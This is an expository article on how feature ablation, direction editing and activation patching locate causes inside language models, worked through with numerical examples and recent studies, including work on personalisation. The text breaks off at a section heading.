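# Feature ablation and activation patching: locating causes inside language models, on synthetic tasks and in personalisation

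## Model parts, personalisation and what it means to locate a cause

Feature ablation and activation patching are methods for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the contribution the same part made on a different input. The researcher then measures how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and researchers apply them mainly to language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

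Much of what researchers have learned from ablation and patching comes from synthetic tasks, which use pairs of short prompts that differ in one detail and have known correct answers. Chatbot users don't write in matched pairs, so whether a component that matters on such prompts also matters in ordinary text is a separate question. It is especially hard to answer for personalisation, where a model's output changes because of information about the user, such as a line in a profile or a spelling habit spread over twenty messages.

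### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A transformer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

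Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "in", a head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average the value vectors, and adds the result to the stream at "in". This is how a head can carry information about the Colosseum to the end of the sentence. An MLP works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. MLPs often supply stored facts.

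Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Over all the layers, this makes the final stream the sum of the embedding and of everything that the heads and MLPs have added on the way. A researcher can delete or exchange one term of that sum and let the rest of the computation run.

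The terms are not independent, though. A head in layer 3 changes the input of every later layer, so deleting its output alters the outputs of many other components. The equation also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues approximate as a fixed factor for any one input, although an intervention can change that factor.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logits at the last position determine the next token. Because attention runs only backwards, that position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. If the logit for "Rome" is well above the logit for "Paris", the model gives "Rome" a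 much higher probability. Researchers commonly measure the effect of an intervention using the gap between two such scores, called the logit difference.

Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a layer's whole output. An activation is the vector that a component produces at one token position. Researchers also intervene on features, which are properties that the network represents in its activations. In practice, a feature is a direction in activation space, often found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

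### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Probing is an older way of looking inside a model. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. Suppose a probe takes the residual stream at the word "in", halfway through the network, and predicts almost without error whether the sentence is about a building in Italy or in France. This shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it to produce "Rome".

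Barez and colleagues describe several ways that inference can fail. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may have learned a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A flexible enough probe may also compute the property itself from signals that do not encode it. In a review of earlier work, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this last problem, called the control task. The researcher gives every word type a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. A large difference is good evidence that the representation encodes the property, but no evidence that the model uses it.

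To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Amnesic probing (2021) removes the property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. For comparison, it also removes an equal number of randomly chosen directions. Its inventors concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

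A probe can identify a model's task from an activation even when changing that activation does not change the task the model performs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a simple task, such as writing a word in capitals, and then a new word to treat in the same way. A probe identified which of eight tasks was under way with 100 per cent accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. Cheng and Zhang then replaced that activation with the average activation from prompts for a different task, but the model did not switch tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they changed. Setting the activation to zero in layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent.

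Replacing the activations at all the example tokens together, in layer 8, did make the model switch tasks. For one pair of tasks it switched in 96 per cent of 50 trials, although the average over all 56 pairs was only about 17 per cent. This success is less instructive than the failure, because replacing the activations at every example token in an early layer is close to replacing the examples themselves, so we would expect the task to change sometimes.

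Interventions sometimes confirm that a model uses the information a probe finds. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports probes that recover running counts almost perfectly from the residual streams of two models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the study then patched the part of the activation that carried the counts. This restored task scores far better than patching random parts of the same size.

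An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other components may carry the same information. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not prove that the removed information was unused. For example, the model did not need the activation that was zeroed at one position in layer 14, perhaps because the other examples still indicated the task.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

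The vocabulary for such experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. In Judea Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators.

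Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" as the next word and 22.4 per cent to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The mediator can be a single attention head. To measure its indirect effect, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the head the activation it would have had with "man". If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure), the indirect effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the word to "man" but keeps the head's activation from "nurse". If the ratio then reaches 12 instead of 13.1, the direct effect is 12/0.14 − 1, or about 84.7. Activation patching measures the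 indirect effect when one activation from the "man" run is put into the "nurse" run.

The two invented figures add up to 85.7, less than the total of 92.6, and in a nonlinear network they need not match it. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects did roughly add up to the total for the heads with the largest effects in GPT-2.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the longer version of the study, points out that a researcher can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like, changing one activation and keeping everything else the same. This makes causal effects easier to study in models than in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

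The study made its prompts by putting 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, and added sentences from two existing tests of gender bias. In one of these tests, the model had to continue "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" with either "was caring" or "was screaming". Intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a model with random weights, so the pattern comes from training.

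For single neurons, by contrast, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer when the study used the profession templates. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects spread over all the layers. Where the study locates gender bias in GPT-2 therefore depends on the kind of component, the sentences and the contrast between them.

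The components that activation patching finds depend on which prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence about the location of the Colosseum. Activations copied from "The Louvre is in" reveal the components that deal with the landmark, while activations copied from an Italian version of the original sentence reveal those that deal with the language. Neither comparison reveals components that treat both of its prompts alike. Locating a cause therefore means finding a component that carries a particular difference between inputs through to a particular measure of the output, over a particular set of prompts. Finding such a component does not yet explain the behaviour, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

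### Three things called personalisation

In the most familiar sense, a personalised model has explicit information about its user. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model as one whose response depends on the query and on the user's personal data, such as a profile, past dialogues, reviews or ratings. Often the data are in the prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, included in the model's instructions either summaries of earlier conversations or survey-based descriptions. It also told the model not to speculate beyond this information, so it tested only attributes that the text stated.

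The second sense is implicit personalisation, in which the user never states the attribute. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, introduce it with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American user, for whom the ball is brown, while a British user would have written "colour" and probably meant the black and white one. In their causal diagram, the text leads to both its meaning and the user's inferred background, and both can influence the answer, so the inferred background is a mediator, like the aspirin.

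Jin and colleagues rewrote each question in the style of another group, kept its meaning, and tested whether the language model's answers differed. They did not intervene on the background the model inferred for the user, because they judged in 2024 that finding and changing it inside the model was beyond interpretability research. In the terms used above, their test measures the total effect of the rewording. Attributing that effect to an inferred background requires the strong assumption that the rewording affects answers only through that background. British spelling could make "black and white" more likely because the two occur together in British text, even if the model does not represent the user as British. Patching and ablation could in principle distinguish these two explanations.

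A conversation history can state information about the user or only imply it. It may contain "I am vegetarian", which an attention head could copy forward, or only a series of requests for lentil recipes, from which the model has to infer that the user is vegetarian. The same components need not be involved in both cases.

In the third sense, the persona belongs to the model instead of the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this role-playing and distinguishes it from personalisation, where the model serves a user with a certain persona. An example is the instruction "You are a retired nurse from Leeds". Such instructions appeal to experimenters because they are short, explicit and easy to vary one word at a time. As in the other two senses, the attributes of a person shift the output.

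With an assigned persona, the model plays a person, whereas in personalisation it adapts to the person it is talking to. A model playing a retired nurse should talk like one, but a model answering a retired nurse should perhaps skip the explanation of blood pressure, and it should not talk as if it had been a nurse itself. Components that matter for the first task may also matter for the second, if the model represents people in the same way whether it is playing them or talking to them. Until someone tests this hypothesis on prompts about users, results on assigned personas are a stand-in for results on personalisation.

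### From templates to real conversations

Text falls on a scale from synthetic to natural. Templates like "The nurse said that" are at the synthetic end, since the researcher controls every word. Conversations that a language model writes to a specification come next, as in *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for implicit personalisation. Each item has a user with hidden attributes, a dialogue history from which a model can infer them, a new question and a reference answer. These conversations are more varied than templates, but each history is still written to reveal a known attribute.

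Benchmarks built from real users' text are closer to the natural end. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list the user attributes revealed by each conversation in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Human annotators then judged the lists. The share of attributes they found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for three synthetic datasets. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

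In over half of the doubtful cases, the model generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In others, it mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, as when it inferred five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. Conversations written to reveal an attribute offer fewer opportunities for such errors.

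Even this benchmark is not fully natural. Zhang and colleagues grouped conversations into users by internet address, kept only active English speakers, and for the later stages paired these users with questions they had never asked, taken from another dataset. The judges were hired annotators, not the users. The most natural data is real conversations, unaltered, in which the person who wrote the history also asked the question and can say whether the answer was good.

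Real text can be less varied than synthetic text. In a plain sample of WildChat users, the extracted attributes differed less from user to user than in two of the three synthetic datasets, partly because so many people talked only about coding. The real users became the more varied group only after the researchers filtered the sample and selected for diversity.

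## Ablation: removing a component, a learned feature or a direction

Researchers usually measure the effect of an ablation by how much worse the model becomes at predicting the correct answer:

effect = loss with the part removed − loss with the part intact.

The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If ablation lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.22 to 1.61, and the effect is 1.39. The effect can also be negative. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, switched off a few attention heads that they had linked to reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 40.0 to 53.3.

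As that example shows, researchers often report accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on addition problems, where it scored 0 per cent, and on a word-copying task, where it scored 99.5 per cent. No ablation could lower the addition score. On the copying task, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Loss could rise on both tasks even when accuracy stayed the same.

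### Removing an attention head

According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Paul Michel and colleagues introduced head ablation in 2019. They zeroed the outputs of the 144 attention heads in BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little. The procedure is simple but slow because each head needs its own run through the test set.

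Researchers can also easily delete the wrong numbers. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, the researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the projection. After the projection, every number is a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs, so zeroing a block of 64 removes a small part of each head's contribution.

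Huang found this mistake in an existing program and compared its results with those of a corrected version. Across all 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Zero, the mean or a value from another prompt

A head has no natural "off" value, even when the researcher ablates it at the right place in the code. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that the researcher always has to replace the head's output with something, and describes three common replacements.

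Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zeros, which measures what the model loses when the head adds nothing. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, which measures what the model loses when the head's output no longer depends on the current prompt. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from another prompt. The head then passes on information that is wrong for the current prompt, which can do more damage than passing on none. If the other prompt is matched to the current one, resample ablation is a form of activation patching.

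Park and colleagues explain the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output on a prompt x into two terms,

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average output and δ(x) is the deviation from it on this prompt. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Suppose a model has to choose between "Rome" and "Paris" after a sentence about a building in Italy. The rest of the network puts the logit for "Rome" 1.0 above the logit for "Paris", and one head adds 2.0, for a logit difference of 3.0. With only two possible answers, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−3)), or 0.049. The table gives the effect of ablating two imaginary heads that both add 2.0 on sentences about Italy but behave differently on sentences about France. The reference set contains equal numbers of sentences about each country.

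| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds on sentences about Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Adds on sentences about France | 1.8 | −2.0 |
| Average | 1.9 | 0 |
| Effect of zero ablation | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Effect of mean ablation | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| Effect of a value from a sentence about France | 0.01 | 1.26 |

Head A pushes the model towards "Rome" whatever the input. Zero ablation cuts the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, which makes the head look important, while mean ablation cuts it only to 2.9. Both results are correct, because the model's confidence in "Rome" depends on head A even though the head carries no information about which country the building is in. That information comes from head B. Zero and mean ablation give the same result for head B because its average output happens to be zero, and only the resampled value reverses the model's answer.

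Zero ablation is therefore the riskiest choice for studying how a model uses information in the prompt, because the measured effect mixes the head's constant contribution with its response to the prompt. As Huang notes, it can also produce activations that never occurred in training, so some of the damage comes from later layers receiving unfamiliar inputs. Mean ablation reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. For example, head B's average output is zero, a value it never produces on any sentence.

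Mean ablation also needs a suitable reference set, which is easy to build for templates, where the same kind of word always appears at the same position, but hard for free text. Park and colleagues tried mean ablation on open-ended mathematics problems whose prompts varied widely in length and content. Removing five supposed reasoning heads lowered the model's score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five other heads. They returned to zero ablation and interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

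Whether the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the experiment. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed whole circuits, sets of components said to carry out a task, from five models. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar agreement for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them lowered performance on school mathematics by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation.

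Other results depend more on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one. In GPT-2 small, its score for ordinary one-at-a-time head ablation was 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means and about 0.70 with resampled values. The gap is widest when researchers reverse the test, keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the same circuit preserved 33 per cent of the model's predictions when zeros replaced the other components, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. When the study removed the circuit instead, the three results differed by at most seven points. A claim that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour therefore means little unless it specifies the replacement value.

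### Comparing the effect with a control

Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage. To test whether a particular set of heads matters more than others, researchers apply the same intervention, as a matched random control, to randomly chosen components that are similar in number, size or activity.

In Huang's copying task, each prompt contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to pick the five heads with the largest effects and tested those heads on the other half. Testing on new prompts matters because the top of any ranking is partly luck. On the new prompts, removing the five heads raised the loss by 0.412 on average. The average rise was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the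 fully random sets raised the loss as much as the chosen set.

The five heads clearly matter, but perhaps not specifically for copying, because removing them also raised the loss on the addition problems. The loss rose 0.139 more on copying than on addition, but this gap could be due to chance, since random sets of heads sometimes produced one at least as large (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts, the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Removing heads that do general work early in the network would produce the same pattern, and four of the five were in the first two layers.

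A stricter control is therefore to remove the parts that matter for another task. Li and Subramani did this with the circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage, with an average difference in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points for circuits found by one standard method and 5.4 for those found by another.

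Park and colleagues got a more extreme result with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Removing its reasoning heads lowered one mathematics score from 30.0 to 26.6, but removing heads they had linked to trivia questions lowered the scores on all four mathematics and science tests to zero.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature ablation

One reason for such overlap is that a head or an MLP layer has many functions. Researchers who want to remove a single property, such as "the text is about Italy", need a smaller unit. Individual neurons often don't isolate one property either, because a model represents more properties than it has dimensions and has to spread them over shared dimensions.

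Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the standard form as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The first equation, the encoder, converts the activation x into a much longer list z. The function σ keeps most entries of z at zero on any given input. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation from the few entries that are active. Each entry zᵢ is called a latent, and row dᵢ of W_dec is its decoder direction. Training adjusts the matrices so that x̂ is close to x while few latents are active. Researchers treat each latent as a candidate feature and usually label it by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

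The approximation is never perfect. If e is the reconstruction error, the original activation is

x = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e.

To ablate a set S of latents, the researcher subtracts each one's activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream:

x′ = x − Σ_{i in S} zᵢdᵢ.

Nothing else in the sum changes, so the error e remains. Encoding the activation, zeroing the chosen latents, decoding, and adding e back gives the same result.

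Leaving out that last step can ruin the experiment. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder whose reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so the error in a typical case was at least 45 per cent as long as the activation itself. The features they wanted to remove made up only 5.7 per cent of the activation's length. If they had replaced the original with the reconstruction, most of the change would have come from the autoencoder's error. The other way to avoid this problem is to use the reconstruction in both runs, with and without the feature, so that both contain the same error.

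Keeping the error e, however, means that feature ablation cannot remove any information about Italy that e contains. A small effect may then mean only that the autoencoder missed some of that information.

### Removing a direction, or moving it to a midpoint

Direction ablation does not need an autoencoder. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which it credits to Arditi and colleagues (2024). The researcher averages the activations on prompts that have some property, subtracts the average on prompts that lack it, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v. The ablated activation is

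h′ = (I − a vvᵀ)h = h − a(vᵀh)v.

The number vᵀh is the projection of h onto v, or how far the activation extends in that direction. The edit removes all of it when a = 1 and half of it when a = 0.5. Researchers usually apply the edit at every token position and in every layer, so that later layers cannot add the direction back.

Zero may be a poor choice here too. Suppose v separates prompts in American spelling from prompts in British spelling, and that the average projection is 6 for the American prompts and 2 for the British ones. Setting the projection to zero does not make a prompt neutral. It puts the prompt beyond the British average, on the side away from the American one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to direction ablation and proposes affine editing, which removes the projection and adds back a chosen value:

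h′ = h − (vᵀh)v + mv.

On that study's scale, a strength of 0 sets the projection to one group's average, 1 sets it to the other group's average, and 1/2 sets it to the midpoint, which favours neither group. Researchers have also used this edit to neutralise demographic directions in a model that makes hiring decisions.

A vector with two coordinates is enough to compare the three operations. Let h = (5, 3) and v = (1, 0), so the projection of h onto v is its first coordinate. Suppose an autoencoder with no bias term splits h into two latents and an error. The first latent has activation 2 and direction (1, 0), the second has activation 4 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the error is (0.6, −0.2). These sum to h, since (2, 0) + (2.4, 3.2) + (0.6, −0.2) = (5, 3).

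- Feature ablation of the first latent gives (5, 3) − 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 3).
- Direction ablation with a = 1 gives (5, 3) − 5 × (1, 0) = (0, 3).
- Affine editing to the midpoint of 2 and 6 gives (0, 3) + 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 3).

The first latent points exactly along v, yet removing it leaves a projection of 3, with 2.4 from the second latent, whose direction overlaps with v, and 0.6 from the error. Direction ablation removes the whole projection, including the second latent's part, which may represent something else. If the researcher had ablated the first latent and left out the error, the result would have been (2.4, 3.2), and the second coordinate would have changed even though the first latent contributes nothing to it.

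### Choosing which features to remove

An autoencoder has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers need a way to choose a few to ablate. The simplest is to pick the latents that correlate most with a label, such as those whose activity differs most between American and British prompts. These latents may correlate with the label only because they respond to particular words. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by George Ma and colleagues, in which latents that were more active on reasoning text often reflected its vocabulary rather than the reasoning.

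A second way uses a linear probe with weight vector w. The researcher picks the latents whose decoder directions dᵢ align best with w, meaning those with the largest |wᵀdᵢ|. The third way is gradient attribution. The researcher calculates how much a small change in each latent would change the model's output, averages the size of this effect over many prompts, and picks the latents with the largest averages.

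Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the second and third ways pick the same features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements such as simple facts about cities and inventors, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They used an existing probe to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an autoencoder at layer 20, once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

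The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents. That is more than chance would give (fewer than one), but a researcher who used only one ranking would miss most of the top latents in the other. Tiwari and colleagues next ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
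| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The model does use the direction the probe found, although the study's title suggests otherwise. As the first row shows, removing that whole direction flipped more answers than removing any of the sets of latents. Choosing latents by alignment alone failed because it ignores whether a latent is ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their actual contribution to the probe's output, which is alignment multiplied by activity, they recovered nearly the whole effect. The gradient ranking has a similar weakness. It measures sensitivity to a small change, so a latent that is almost always zero can rank highly even though removing it changes almost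 nothing.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Ablation made the model less inclined to say "True" without making it more honest.

The size of the contrast is uncertain. When the researchers chose the latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, with slightly larger sets, ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and ablating those aligned only with the probe flipped 8.5 per cent. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

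The random latents are a weak comparison because most latents are at zero on any given prompt, so subtracting 16 random ones usually subtracts almost nothing. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, ablated single latents 303 times in a small model, Pythia-410M. The strength of a latent's activation had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the resulting change in the model's output probabilities. A fair control therefore has to match the chosen features in activity as well as in number.

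### Features for a single word

Two studies from 2026 used such controls. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the simplest kind of feature, which responds to a single word and its variants. Researchers know in advance which output should change when they remove such a feature.

They searched 3.9 million latents from six models and three families of autoencoders with different training methods, GemmaScope (which they group with an older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope and BatchTopK. For the ablations, they picked latents whose decoder direction was close to the embedding of one token and much less close to any other. Only a small fraction passed, between 1 and 328 latents per layer in the models they tested at full depth. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted the latent wherever it was active, and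 measured the change in the logit of its token. As a control, they subtracted other latents from the same autoencoder whose average activity was within a factor of two of the ablated latent's.

Removing a single-token latent lowered the logit for its token significantly more than the control did in 178 of 208 conditions, each condition being one layer of one model with one autoencoder. The exceptions were mostly in the small model Gemma-3-1B, where removing GemmaScope latents had this effect in only 9 of 26 layers.

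The effects were statistically significant but often small. The token's logit dropped by an average of 0.52 for numbers, 0.22 for function words such as "the", and only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample. For 87 per cent of these nouns, the logit changed by no more than 0.1. Ablations late in the network lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as early ones, while early ablations disturbed more of the layers in between.

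Liu and Deng found much larger effects in a similar test. They removed latents linked to a coherent group of tokens, and compared each with another latent of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the linked latent changed the logit of its main token more than removing its partner did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against at most 0.13 for the partners. But they tested each latent only on the prompt where it was most active, which shows how large its effect can be. Cho and colleagues averaged over every place where a latent was active at all, which is closer to measuring its usual effect.

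Cho and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the activation could make up for a missing latent. Immediately after the ablation, in the same layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream, and ranked all the tokens by score. They counted a latent as recovered if its token's rank number no more than doubled, for example from 10 to 20. This was true of 96 to 98 per cent of latents with LlamaScope, and 62 to 71 per cent with GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models. Other latents in the same layer probably carry the same word, since no later layer has run at this point and self-repair by later components therefore cannot explain the recovery.

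Whether a feature seems indispensable may therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because every LlamaScope autoencoder in the study came from a Llama-type model and none of the others did. On the same Gemma models, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than GemmaScope latents for the same tokens. But the difference reversed when the researchers changed only the rule that decides which latents are active, so some other part of the training is probably the cause.

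### Features for learning from examples

A model also needs features that work for any word, such as those that help it to follow a pattern in the prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for them in Gemma-2-2B with four tasks that a model can solve only by using examples or rules in its prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same random words
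- giving the label that the prompt had attached to certain trigger words
- completing an invented rule, such as "Every storpist is a", with "stopin"
- translating a word after seeing other translations.

They used three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 latents each, and kept the latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90 per cent of a task's prompts. This left between 4 and 78 latents for each combination of task and autoencoder. They did not select latents for their effect on the answer, so any effect found in the ablation was not a result of the selection.

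The researchers then removed each set at the last position of the prompt, keeping the reconstruction error. They used only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. For each set they also ran 20 controls, each removing the same number of other latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives the accuracy after removal, with the control average in brackets.

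| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the chosen latents did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 combinations. In the most striking case, removing 9 of 65,000 latents eliminated more than 80 per cent of the model's correct answers on the labelling task, while removing equally active latents eliminated about 6 per cent. The effect was much weaker for the ReLU autoencoder on the copying task, with a drop of 4.3 points against 1.7 for the controls.

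These controls rule out that removing any active latents would have had the same effect, but not that the latents have some general function, such as marking that an answer comes next. With the TopK autoencoder, four of the five copying latents were also among the nine labelling latents. Huang and Li and Subramani had the same difficulty with heads and circuits, and the remedy would be the same, to remove the latents on an unrelated task and measure the effect.

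Hoang and colleagues also found that, for the latents from these tasks, removing the same latent rarely changed the logits in a consistent direction across prompts. The subtraction always runs along the latent's decoder direction, but later layers process the result together with the rest of the prompt. The inconsistency makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, since the word to be copied is different each time, but it means that an average over prompts can hide most of what a feature does.

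### Removing part of the prompt

Researchers can also ablate input features in the prompt. If a user's profile contains the line "Occupation: nurse", they can delete the line and compare the model's answers with and without it. They can instead replace the line with "Occupation: not given" or with another user's occupation. These three options are much like zero, mean and resample ablation, respectively. Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves every later token, so a suitable control is to delete another line of similar length.

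This kind of ablation needs no access to the model's activations, so it works on any chatbot. It measures the total effect of the line on the answer but doesn't show which components carry that effect. It also helps little when the user never states the attribute, because deleting a spelling habit or a run of recipe requests would change the conversation. In such cases, some researchers ablate the internal features that respond to attributes such as the user's gender or age.

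## Activation patching: copying an internal state from one run into another

Researchers using activation patching usually choose two prompts that differ in only one detail, to find the components that carry that detail to the output.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates the method on GPT-2 small with the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and much of the evidence about patching comes from it.

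### The procedure

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the one saved from the clean run. Later layers then work from the changed value.
4. Compare the output with the output from step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, position or attention head of interest.

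Each prompt has 14 tokens and the model has 12 layers, so a sweep over the residual stream takes 168 patched runs. A sweep over all 144 heads at every position takes 2,016.

When Nanda patched the residual stream, only two positions mattered. In the early layers, restoring the activation at the giver's name brought back the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token. The effect had to start at the giver's name, because the prompts differ only there, and end at the last position, because the model's answer comes from it. The sweep also shows that the information moves directly from one position to the other within about two layers, but not what the information is. The heads in those layers might copy the giver's name itself, or only a signal that this name has appeared before.

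### Denoising, noising and the normalised score

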